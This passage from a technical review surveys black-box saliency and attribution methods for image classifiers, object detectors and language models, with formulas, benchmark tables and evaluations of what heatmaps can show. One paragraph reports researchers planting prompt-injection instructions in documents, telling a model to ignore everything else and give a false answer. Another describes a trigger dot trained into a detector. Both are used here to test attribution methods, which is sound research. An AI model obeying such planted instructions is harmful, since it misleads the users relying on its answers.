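where $M^{(i)}$ is the mask $M$ with only region $i$'s value redrawn. A region scores highly if redrawing it often changes the output, whatever else is visible. The masks use every level of brightness from 0 to 1, and the program spaces them evenly through the range of possibilities instead of drawing them independently.

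The total index detects effects that cancel out in RISE's average. For the model that returns 1 when exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is visible, the index with binary masks is 1 for $A$ and $B$ and 0 for the ignored region, whereas RISE gave all three the same score. The index doesn't distinguish the OR model from the AND model, since $A$ and $B$ get two thirds in both. It also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the score. A variant adds a sign by covering each region once in the complete picture and checking whether the score falls or rises.

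The Sobol method needs $n(d+2)$ queries for $d$ regions and $n$ starting masks. Fel and colleagues used an 11 × 11 grid and 32 starting masks, which takes 3,936 queries, while RISE used 8,000. On everyday photographs from MSCOCO, the Sobol method's pointing accuracy with VGG16 was 54.6%, compared with 50.8% for RISE. With a 7 × 7 grid and 7,000 queries, the Sobol map had a rank correlation of 0.97 with its own 10,000-query version, compared with 0.73 for RISE. This correlation shows that the map is stable, but not that it is free of distortion.

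Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, use the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures whether two quantities are statistically related in any way. For $n$ masks, they estimate it for each patch as

$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)$$

The table $K$ records which pairs of masks both show or both hide the patch, $L$ records which pairs have similar scores, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The result is large if masks that both show or both hide the patch also tend to have similar scores. In effect, HSIC compares the full distribution of scores with the patch visible and with it hidden, while RISE compares only the averages.

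HSIC has no sign either. When calculated for single patches, it also misses the model that needs exactly one of $A$ and $B$, because knowing whether $A$ is visible doesn't help predict the output. The same queries can reveal such cases if the program calculates HSIC for each pair of patches and subtracts the two patches' individual values. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers (9.2) exceeded the highest value for a single patch, around the eye and forehead (8.2). Novello and colleagues chose that picture because it showed the effect, and many pictures have no strong interactions.

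The HSIC tests used 764 and 1,536 queries on a 7 × 7 grid, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each table cell lists the deletion score, then the insertion score.

| Method | Seconds per map | ResNet50 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8.4 | 0.114 / 0.554 | 0.106 / 0.485 | 0.113 / 0.439 | 0.115 / 0.443 |
| Sobol | 5.3 | 0.121 / 0.370 | 0.109 / 0.313 | 0.104 / 0.309 | 0.107 / 0.331 |
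| HSIC, 764 queries | 1.0 | 0.106 / 0.470 | 0.100 / 0.387 | 0.095 / 0.357 | 0.094 / 0.381 |
| HSIC, 1,536 queries | 1.7 | 0.105 / 0.481 | 0.099 / 0.395 | 0.094 / 0.366 | 0.093 / 0.392 |

HSIC beat RISE on deletion for every network while using a fraction of the computation, but RISE clearly won every insertion comparison. Novello and colleagues suggest that sharp maps score better on deletion, while spread-out maps, which also restore secondary evidence, score better on insertion. HSIC's weaker insertion results may also arise because its scores have no sign, so its maps can restore evidence for a rival class early.

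Sobol's advantage over RISE is less certain. In their own test, Fel and colleagues found that Sobol had better deletion scores than RISE on all four networks, but in this table RISE does better on ResNet50 and VGG16. The two papers report the same Sobol deletion scores to three decimals, but different scores for RISE.

RISE users can also get some of the savings by running fewer masks. On Sakowicz's single-object photographs, cutting the number of masks from 4,000 to 500 worsened the average deletion score from 0.091 to 0.105 and the average insertion score from 0.670 to 0.651. A fair test of HSIC's efficiency would use the same number of queries for both methods and divide RISE's pixel scores by the actual visibility.

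### Ranking regions one by one

Newer methods search for the best order in which to reveal the picture's regions. Greedy search starts from a blank picture and repeatedly adds whichever remaining region gives the highest score, until it has ranked them all. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about 4,100 queries for 64 regions. PhaseWin, an earlier shortcut, took about 1,800 on ResNet-101 but usually found a worse order.

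Greedy search has trouble with evidence that works only in combination. In the AND model, neither $A$ nor $B$ raises the score alone, so the first step has no reason to choose either. The July 2026 paper by Gu and colleagues addresses this by giving the search a better starting point, in two ways:

- CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups, tests each group, and then tests pairs of the best ones. The search starts with the most useful regions from the winner.
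- TRACE draws random masks that each show exactly $k$ regions and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then draws new masks that favour the regions those had in common, and repeats. The best mask can serve as the explanation itself or as the start of a full ranking.

Starting greedy search from TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 on the main set of photographs, with fewer queries in total, when the model was CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. On ResNet-101, the insertion score rose less, from 0.841 to 0.848, with about 3,700 queries instead of 4,100. The deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. CoPAIR helped more on another version of CLIP (0.668 to 0.704) but slightly lowered greedy search's insertion score on ResNet-101.

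Gu and colleagues report that search methods perform much better than other kinds, including RISE and HSIC. Much of that lead arises because the search chooses regions to raise the score of a partly revealed picture, which is almost exactly what the insertion test measures. The search may also find fragments that happen to raise the network's score, as Fong and Vedaldi's early searches did, and the worse deletion scores are a reason for caution. Like those searches, it has to start again for each class. TRACE's results vary somewhat from run to run, and the user must choose $k$ in advance.

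### What to report with a map

Anyone publishing a RISE map should report the items on Sarpong and Commey's checklist, such as the grid, $p$ and the number of masks. They should also report how they smoothed the masks, whether they divided by expected or actual visibility, and the average masked score, which is the map's neutral value.

The noise is easy to report because measuring it takes no extra queries. The user splits the masks into two halves, makes a map from each and calculates their correlation $r$. Two maps that each used the full number of masks would have a correlation of about

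$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

so a correlation of 0.8 between the halves implies about 0.89 for the full maps. This check can't detect distortion, since both halves share the same kind of mask. For that, the user needs a second map with a different grid and $p$, such as 9 × 9 cells at 0.25 beside the usual 7 × 7 at 0.5, and should publish both if they disagree about the region in question.

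## How is RISE adapted to detectors, captions and language models?

RISE needs one score for each masked input. The score can be any measure of how much of the original output remains after masking, not just a class probability. Researchers have adapted RISE to explain detected objects, words in captions and matched pairs of faces by changing mainly the score, while keeping the random masking and the weighted sum. Language models need more changes because the input is text, the output can be long and some services don't return probabilities.

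### Object detectors

An object detector produces many proposals for each picture and then discards most of them. D-RISE treats each proposal as a list of numbers, the detection vector:

$$d = [L,\ O,\ P]$$

$L$ gives the corners of the box, $O$ (the objectness) is the probability that the box contains any object, and $P$ lists the probability of each class. To explain a detection, the user writes it as a target vector $d_t$, with an objectness of 1, a probability of 1 for its class and 0 for every other class.

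Masking can move the box, change the class or make the detector less sure that anything is there. Petsiuk and colleagues combine all three effects in one similarity between the target and a proposal $d_j$:

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t \rVert\, \lVert P_j \rVert} \cdot O_j$$

IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The middle factor is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. Because the factors are multiplied, a proposal with a low value for any factor gets a low score. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, have no objectness score, so D-RISE leaves out the last factor for them.

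No proposal for the masked picture corresponds to the target in advance. D-RISE therefore compares the target with all of them and uses the highest similarity as the mask's weight, $w = \max_j s(d_t, d_j)$. Suppose the target is a fire hydrant and the detector returns three proposals for one masked copy:

| Proposal | Box overlap | Class cosine | Objectness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably a hydrant, in a box a fifth too short | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | **0.64** |
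| Probably a bottle, in exactly the right box | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A different hydrant across the street | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0 |

The first proposal gives "hydrant" a probability of 0.6, "bottle" 0.3 and "person" 0.1, so its cosine is $0.6/\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.88$. The mask gets a weight of 0.64. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RISE. One set of queries can explain every detection in the picture, because the program can compare the same proposals with each target.

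The single weight doesn't show whether masking moved the box or changed the class. A user could find out by recording the three factors separately for the winning proposal and making a map from each, without any extra queries. A service that returns only its final boxes is a bigger problem, because once a weakened detection falls below the service's threshold, it disappears from the output and the weight drops abruptly, perhaps to zero.

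Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks with $p = 0.5$ and a 16 × 16 grid. On an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, explaining all the detections in one picture took about 70 seconds for the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. XAITK, an open-source toolkit that grew out of DARPA's programme, includes both RISE and D-RISE. The explanation library in Intel's OpenVINO project includes RISE.

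They compared D-RISE with two white-box methods on YOLOv3's detections in the MS-COCO validation pictures:

| Method | Peak inside the box | Peak inside the outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

The comparison favours D-RISE in two ways. The white-box methods explained only the class probability, which in YOLOv3 makes Grad-CAM highlight every object of a similar kind instead of the one being explained. The deletion and insertion tests also used D-RISE's own similarity as the score. The results still show that a method for classifiers can't be applied to a detector without changes.

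### Evidence outside the box

A heatmap can add to the box that a detector draws around each object, because detectors also use what lies outside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues found this when they studied YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. In their examples, ski poles helped to detect skis and a tap helped to detect a sink.

To check whether such cases were typical, they cropped and aligned the maps for all detections of a category and averaged them. The average map for "sink" had high values above the box. They then realised that the people who labelled the training pictures had not counted the tap as part of the sink, although it is nearly always just above it. For "person", the upper body mattered most, while for "giraffe" the importance was spread over the whole animal. Coarse masks smear importance across the edge of a box, which could explain some of the importance outside it, but the averages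 came from a finer 30 × 30 grid.

D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed, because the user can supply a target vector with the box and class that should have been detected. In one photograph the detector missed a backpack, yet the map for "backpack" marked its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such cases the detector recognised the features and the failure came later, perhaps when it discarded overlapping boxes. If the map marks nothing relevant, the detector probably never learned the features. Before drawing either conclusion, a user should check that the similarity weights aren't all close to zero.

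When a detection is wrong, the user can make one map for the predicted box and class and another for the correct box and class, then take the difference between the two maps. In a picture where the box around an umbrella was too large, the difference was concentrated on the handle. In another picture, the detector labeled a television as a microwave, apparently because of the television's surroundings.

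### A planted flaw and a user study

The most convincing test used a detector with a known flaw. Petsiuk and colleagues added a coloured dot to a corner of every bounding box around a fire hydrant or stop sign in MS-COCO, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered pictures. Compared with normal training, its average precision on ordinary pictures was 11% lower for hydrants, 13% lower for stop signs and unchanged for other objects.

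They then moved the dot. On empty background, it could make the detector report a hydrant, and the D-RISE map marked the dot. Inside a hydrant's box, it made the predicted box narrower. The average map for hydrants also had a clear spot in the top left corner, where the dot had been during training, so someone who didn't know about the flaw could have discovered it from that map.

In one less clear case, the detector labelled a hydrant "bottle". The researchers had planted the flaw themselves, but their paper interprets the map in two ways. The main text attributes the label to the hydrant's bottle-like top, while a figure caption attributes it to the dot.

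The user study compared YOLOv3, which had a mean average precision of 55.3%, with the smaller YOLOv3-Tiny, which had 33.1%. The researchers chose 242 objects that both detectors had detected correctly and asked 32 people to compare the two D-RISE maps, collecting five responses per object. Participants judged YOLOv3's map better in 50.2% of responses and YOLOv3-Tiny's in 27.4%. This suggests that better detectors tend to produce maps that people find more sensible. The study doesn't test whether the maps are faithful, since participants saw only the picture and the maps.

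### Captions, faces and colours

A captioning model writes a description of a picture one word at a time. In the original RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues explain a word by scoring each masked picture with the probability of that word, given the words before it:

$$f(I \odot M) = P[w_k \mid I \odot M,\ w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1}]$$

For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", the RISE paper shows separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The sentence doesn't have to be one the model generated, so the paper also shows a map for "white" as the first word. It presents these maps as a small illustration and does not measure their quality.

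In face verification, a network turns each of two photographs into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face, and accepts them as the same person if the embeddings are similar enough. S-RISE, from Lu and Ebrahimi's *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023), weights each mask by that similarity. It masks one photograph and leaves the other intact, then swaps them, so each face gets its own map. It uses 1,000 iterations by default and builds its masks from soft round spots at random positions, much like the holes in Bubbles.

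Lu and Ebrahimi apply this to matching and non-matching pairs separately. Earlier work looked for regions of a face that were both similar to another photograph of the same person and different from a stranger's. Lu and Ebrahimi object that these need not be the same regions, and that a real system checks the similarity of two photographs against a threshold rather than comparing three photographs. They also adapt the deletion test to this decision by measuring the share of pixels that must be removed before the similarity falls below the threshold.

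RELAX, a method for explaining embeddings, does a similar calculation with only one photograph. It compares the embedding of each masked copy with that of the complete photograph, so it can explain a network that has no classes.

The fill can vary as well as the score. *MC-RISE*, the method in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, paints each hidden cell in a colour chosen at random from a fixed set and makes one map per colour:

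$$S_k(u) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid u \text{ painted in colour } k] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid u \text{ left visible}]$$

In a photograph of a stop sign, the map for red stood out around the edge of the sign, and the maps for the other four colours were much weaker. An ordinary heatmap would mark the edge without showing that its colour mattered. The colour maps are less precise, however, because each pixel appears in a given colour in only a tenth of the masked pictures if a program hides half the cells and uses five colours.

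The same paper also removes RISE's constant. Values ran from 0.016 to 0.023 in one of its ordinary RISE maps and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another, so no single threshold could separate important from unimportant pixels in both.

### Hiding text and scoring a long answer

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program can hide single tokens, sentences or entire documents, as well as image patches if the model also accepts pictures. Because language models accept inputs of any length, the program can simply delete a sentence, which is an advantage text has over pictures. Deleting single words often leaves broken grammar, so some methods replace them with a mask symbol. This is safest with a model trained on that symbol, such as Madsen and colleagues' model.

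The output is harder to handle. If the program let the model write a new answer to each masked prompt, it would have to judge how much each new text resembled the original. The usual solution is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate how probable it would be given the masked prompt. For an answer with tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ and a masked prompt $x_S$, this is

$$P(r \mid x_S) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid x_S,\ r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

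which extends RISE's captioning score from one word to all of them. Suppose the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. If hiding a sentence lowers the second to 0.1, the product falls to 0.045, an eighth of its former value. The model doesn't write anything new, so each query is a single pass.

To explain one sentence of a longer answer, the program multiplies only that sentence's token probabilities and leaves the earlier sentences in place. This can hide a source's influence. If an earlier sentence states a date, the model can copy it from there even after the program has deleted the document that supplied the date. The score also depends on exact wording, so it may fall sharply even when the model would have given the same answer in other words.

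### Tracing an answer to its sources

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this score to find which sentences in supplied documents led a model to make a statement. The paper distinguishes this from finding sentences that support the statement. A sentence that the model misread contributed to the statement without supporting it, and someone investigating the error would want to see that sentence.

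ContextCite deletes a random selection of sentences, with every selection equally likely, and records the probability $P$ of the original statement. It then fits a linear surrogate to the log-odds, which unlike a probability have no upper or lower limit:

$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score. This is close to LIME without the proximity weights, so apart from the effect of the lasso penalty, the scores estimate Banzhaf values for the log-odds.

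In one example, 32 queries were enough for ContextCite on a text of 98 sentences, whereas RISE uses thousands for 49 cells. ContextCite needs so few because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and the lasso uses this by setting most weights to zero. One pass over the answer also gives the probabilities of all its tokens, so the same queries can explain each sentence of the answer.

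Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 queries it matched or beat all the alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time, and more queries, up to 256, could improve it further. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Adding up the method's scores also accurately predicted how random deletions would change the statement's probability.

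The researchers also planted instructions in the documents, such as an order to ignore everything else and give a false answer. When such an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Like the coloured dot, this is good evidence because the researchers knew the correct explanation. It is also an easy case, since a successful attack depends on one passage.

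The main drawback is that every new example needs its own deletions and surrogate, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes. The paper instead proposes a white-box method that learns to use attention weights.

### Words that only matter together

ContextCite gives each sentence one score, so it can't distinguish the OR model from the AND model any better than RISE can. This is a serious limitation for text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair.

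SPEX writes the model's score as a sum over groups of features. If $S$ is the set of visible features, then

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

where $F(T)$ is the Fourier coefficient of the group $T$. For a single feature, the coefficient is minus half its Banzhaf value. For a pair, it is a quarter of the interaction defined earlier, so it is −0.25 for the OR model and +0.25 for the AND model. The coefficients for groups therefore contain the information that a heatmap leaves out.

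A prompt with 100 words has $2^{100}$ possible groups. SPEX assumes that nearly all of their coefficients are close to zero. It designs its masks with an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal, and then decodes the scores to find the few groups that matter. Kang and colleagues report that the surrogate predicted the model's scores for new masks up to 20% better than methods with one score per feature. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was the three sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer the question.

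Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o mini, with a modified version of the trolley problem. The trolley was heading away from the five people, but the model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. The score was the model's raw, log-odds-like value for the answer "true". One of the strongest groups had a negative effect and combined both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", which they take as a sign that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, and replacing "trolley" with another vehicle could test it.

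In another example, the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT described a picture as "A dog playing with a basketball". The patches showing the dog and those showing the ball together raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, while different parts of the dog partly duplicated one another. Such interactions depend on the scale used for the score. If the dog and the ball each made the answer ten times as probable, regardless of the other, they would interact strongly on the probability scale but not at all on the log scale. Kang and colleagues avoid this artefact by scoring generated text on a log scale.

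SPEX's main drawback is that it needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut this about tenfold by using the fact that when a large group of features matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs, fits decision trees to the scores and reads the important groups off the trees. Across four collections of texts and captioned pictures, its surrogates were about 15% to 25% more accurate than a lasso with one weight per feature. About 200 coefficients were usually enough, though that is still a lot for a person to read.

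| Method | What it changes | Score | Queries per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Deletes sentences | Log-odds of the original statement | 32 to 256 |
| SPEX | Masks words, sentences or patches | Class score or log probability of the answer | About 20,000 for 100 features |
| ProxySPEX | Same as SPEX | Same as SPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features |

The ProxySPEX range comes from the formula Butler and colleagues used in their tests, which gives between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ queries for $n$ features. Each query can also take a lot of computation because, as Gu and colleagues point out, a masked picture may have to pass through an image encoder, a stage that combines it with the text, and a language model. They add that users can only run many of the best multimodal models forwards, so masking is a more realistic way to explain them than gradients.

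### When the interface returns only text

All three methods in the table need probabilities, and scoring a fixed answer requires an interface that can return them for text the model didn't just generate. Without one, a smaller open model can score the answer instead. But *AttriBoT* (2024), which tests such shortcuts, found that attributions became less faithful to the original model as the substitute model got smaller.

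For short answers, RISE can work without the model's probabilities. The program can send the question once with each masked input and score the reply 1 if it matches the original answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the service picks replies at random according to their probabilities, the scores equal the probabilities on average, so the map is noisier but not distorted. If the probabilities average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.25, so the same precision takes about six times as many masks. Drawing new masks is more efficient than repeating the question with the same mask. If the service always gives its most probable reply, the map shows only what changes that reply, like a Bubbles map of right and wrong answers.

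Long answers almost never match word for word. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare whole sets of answers by their meaning. They replace a token with one of its nearest neighbours in meaning, collect several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one, and turn them all into embeddings. The difference between the two sets is the energy distance:

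$$E = 2\,\overline{d}(Y, Y') - \overline{d}(Y, Y) - \overline{d}(Y', Y')$$

The first term is the average distance between an original answer $Y$ and an altered one $Y'$, and the other two subtract the variation within each set. This matters because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between two single answers may be due to chance. In one of their examples, a model's legal advice changed with the name of the person asking, which should have been irrelevant.

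The method takes many queries. A 50-token prompt, with five neighbours per token and 20 answers per version, would need 5,020 answers. The method also measures the effect of replacing a word rather than masking it, so a word can be essential to the answer and still get a low score if swapping in its neighbour leaves the answers similar. Rauba and colleagues rely on illustrative examples and checks of their settings rather than comparisons with other methods, arguing that the task is new.

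A method from August 2026 moves nearly all the work to a training stage. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, collect a model's prompts and responses and train a second network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. This network gives a low "energy" $\mathcal{E}$ to sentences that belong together. They then train a third network, the interpreter, to choose a mask $m$ over the prompt's sentences that makes the following as small as possible:

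$$\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{chosen}},\, y) - \mathcal{E}(x_{\text{rest}},\, y) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the sentence to explain. The chosen sentences should fit $y$ well and the remaining ones badly, and the last term keeps the selection short. Once trained, the interpreter explains a new response without querying the original model. Rezaee and colleagues report that its attributions are competitive with those of other methods.

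The evidence is weaker because nobody has changed this particular prompt to see what happens. The interpreter may select a sentence because it usually goes with that kind of response, even if it had no effect on this one. Rezaee and colleagues describe the results as observational rather than causal. The method seems best suited to picking out a few sentences to delete, to test whether the response changes.

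### Small changes to the prompt

With language models, the explanation can also change when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured interactions between the words of multiple-choice questions, then changed only the template around the questions, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. Many reversed sign, and others more than doubled or fell by more than half.

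In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across 50 open models, larger groups of words were generally less stable than small ones. Qin and colleagues interpret this as instability in the model's internal logic, but some of it comes from the arithmetic. The interaction of four words adds and subtracts 16 scores, so if each score shifts independently by a small random amount, the interaction shifts by about four times as much.

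The instability could also come mainly from how the model handles masked prompts, since all but one of the scores in the calculation come from masked prompts. Either way, an explanation made with one template may not hold for another. A user can check this by repeating the analysis with a harmless change of format, which doubles the number of queries, and then keep only the words or groups that stand out both times.

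## What can a person conclude from a heatmap?

Repeating an analysis can show that a bright region is not due to chance, but not how to interpret it. People usually conclude that the network relies on that region. Many also use the heatmap to judge whether the network has a hidden flaw or whether its answer is right. Researchers have tested these conclusions with proofs and with experiments on people, and some are much better supported than others.

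### Does the network rely on the bright region?

"Relies on" is vague, so Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a model's output rises, falls or stays the same when one feature of the input changes a little. A loan applicant might ask this about a credit score, and a tester might ask it about a watermark on an X-ray. They prove that, for a large family of attribution methods, using the scores to answer this question can be no better than guessing at random.

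The family consists of methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. As before, complete means that the scores add up to the change in output, measured here from the model's average output over a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. Linear has a narrower meaning here than it did for RISE. It means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

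The theorem also assumes that the baseline sometimes falls outside the range of small changes the user is asking about, and that the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can behave this way.

Suppose the user sees only the scores and has to say whether the model is rising or falling. Let $\text{Spec}$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising models, and $\text{Sens}$ the lowest over all the falling ones. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each. The theorem says that, however the user interprets the scores,

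$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \leq 1$$

The proof uses models in which only one feature matters. For these, completeness and linearity force the feature's score to be

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline. The average includes outputs from outside the range, so tilting the straight lines there can give $\phi$ any value without changing the model's behaviour inside the range. A rising model and a falling one can therefore have the same score. If the user answers "falling" with probability $h$ on seeing that score, then $\text{Spec}$ is at most $1-h$ and $\text{Sens}$ is at most $h$, so they add up to no more than 1.

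In a small example of the problem, the input is 0.8, the baseline is 0, and each model's output changes linearly between the values in the table.

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.7)$ | $f(0.8)$ | $f(0.9)$ | Score | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Output rises |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | Output falls |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
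| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Output rises |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond differently to a small increase. Models A and D respond identically but have different scores. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature is unimportant. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an analysis of cancer trials that treated eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

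### Does the theorem apply to RISE?

RISE is not complete, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. But the proof needs completeness only for models in which the features act separately, and RISE behaves like a complete method for those models. With binary masks, covering a feature in such a model always changes the score by the same amount, $f(x) - f(b)$, where $b$ is the fill value. A user can recover this effect from a RISE map by removing the constant, and it has the same form as $\phi$. With a fill value of 0, RISE gives models A, B and C the same flat map, with a value of 0.5. It is no better than SHAP at showing how these models respond to small changes.

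Most people looking at a heatmap just want to know whether the score would fall if they covered the bright region in the complete photograph. A RISE map cannot guarantee an answer to this either, as the AND and OR models showed. With 49 cells, each value in the map is calculated from the scores of $2^{48}$ masked pictures. The complete photograph is only one of them, so its score hardly affects the map.

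These are worst cases, and training doesn't produce arbitrary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test did not include RISE, and it was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people don't read heatmaps one pixel at a time.

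Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE among the methods that seem to work better than SHAP and integrated gradients on many tasks, but add that nobody has established mathematically when such methods are reliable. They recommend deciding exactly what the question is and then querying the model about it directly. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by $\varepsilon$. The chance that $n$ random tests detect such an effect is at least

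$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The number grows very quickly if several features can change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 queries. Covering one bright region in the complete photograph takes a single query, so a user who has already spent thousands on a RISE map has little excuse for skipping it.

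*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, that one score per feature cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while scores for whole groups can. This limit seems closer to the usual problem with heatmaps, because per-feature scores fail in the same way on the AND and OR models, which are also very simple.

### Would the map expose a hidden flaw?

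A network trained on hospital X-rays may learn to recognise the hospital's label instead of the disease. Such a clue is called spurious because it predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Heatmaps are a popular way to look for spurious clues. In the best-known success, LIME revealed that the wolf classifier depended on snow, a flaw that Ribeiro and colleagues had planted themselves.

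Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They added a clue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to every training picture of one class, then trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis or recognise dog breeds. They counted a network as flawed if adding the clue to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

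They then compared heatmaps from four gradient-based methods, using structural similarity (1 means identical). These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map of a tagged X-ray, against a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged X-ray, against a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
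| Flawed network's map of an untagged X-ray, against the sound network's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, as the first row shows. The second row is not much lower, so the maps also tended to mark the tag when the network ignored it. Someone who saw a bright tag could therefore easily have rejected a sound network.

The last row is harder to interpret. Even on pictures without a tag, the methods other than guided backpropagation produced rather different maps for flawed and sound networks. But a real tester has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and no heatmap can mark a tag that isn't in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a network relies on a particular visible clue to make heatmaps of pictures that contain it, for the class the clue would favour.

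RISE was not tested, but it should produce fewer false alarms of this kind. Covering a tag that the network ignores doesn't change the class score, so an exact RISE map would give the tag the neutral value if the fill itself had no effect. RISE can't mark an absent clue either, but averaging many maps may help if the clue always appears in the same place. Averaging D-RISE maps helped in this way with the planted dot.

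Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. For flawed classifiers, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Warning people about possible spurious clues did not change either median. The heatmaps seem to have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and were using TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names.

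*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more hopeful answer, arguing that some explanations may reveal spurious clues the user doesn't know about. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation do this.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence that heatmaps can help, from experiments with 1,150 people recruited online. The researchers repeated the wolf and husky experiment with a classifier that relied on the background. Participants studied 15 photographs with the classifier's answers, in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted its answers for seven new photographs. Some participants saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so participants could not do well just by recognising the animal.

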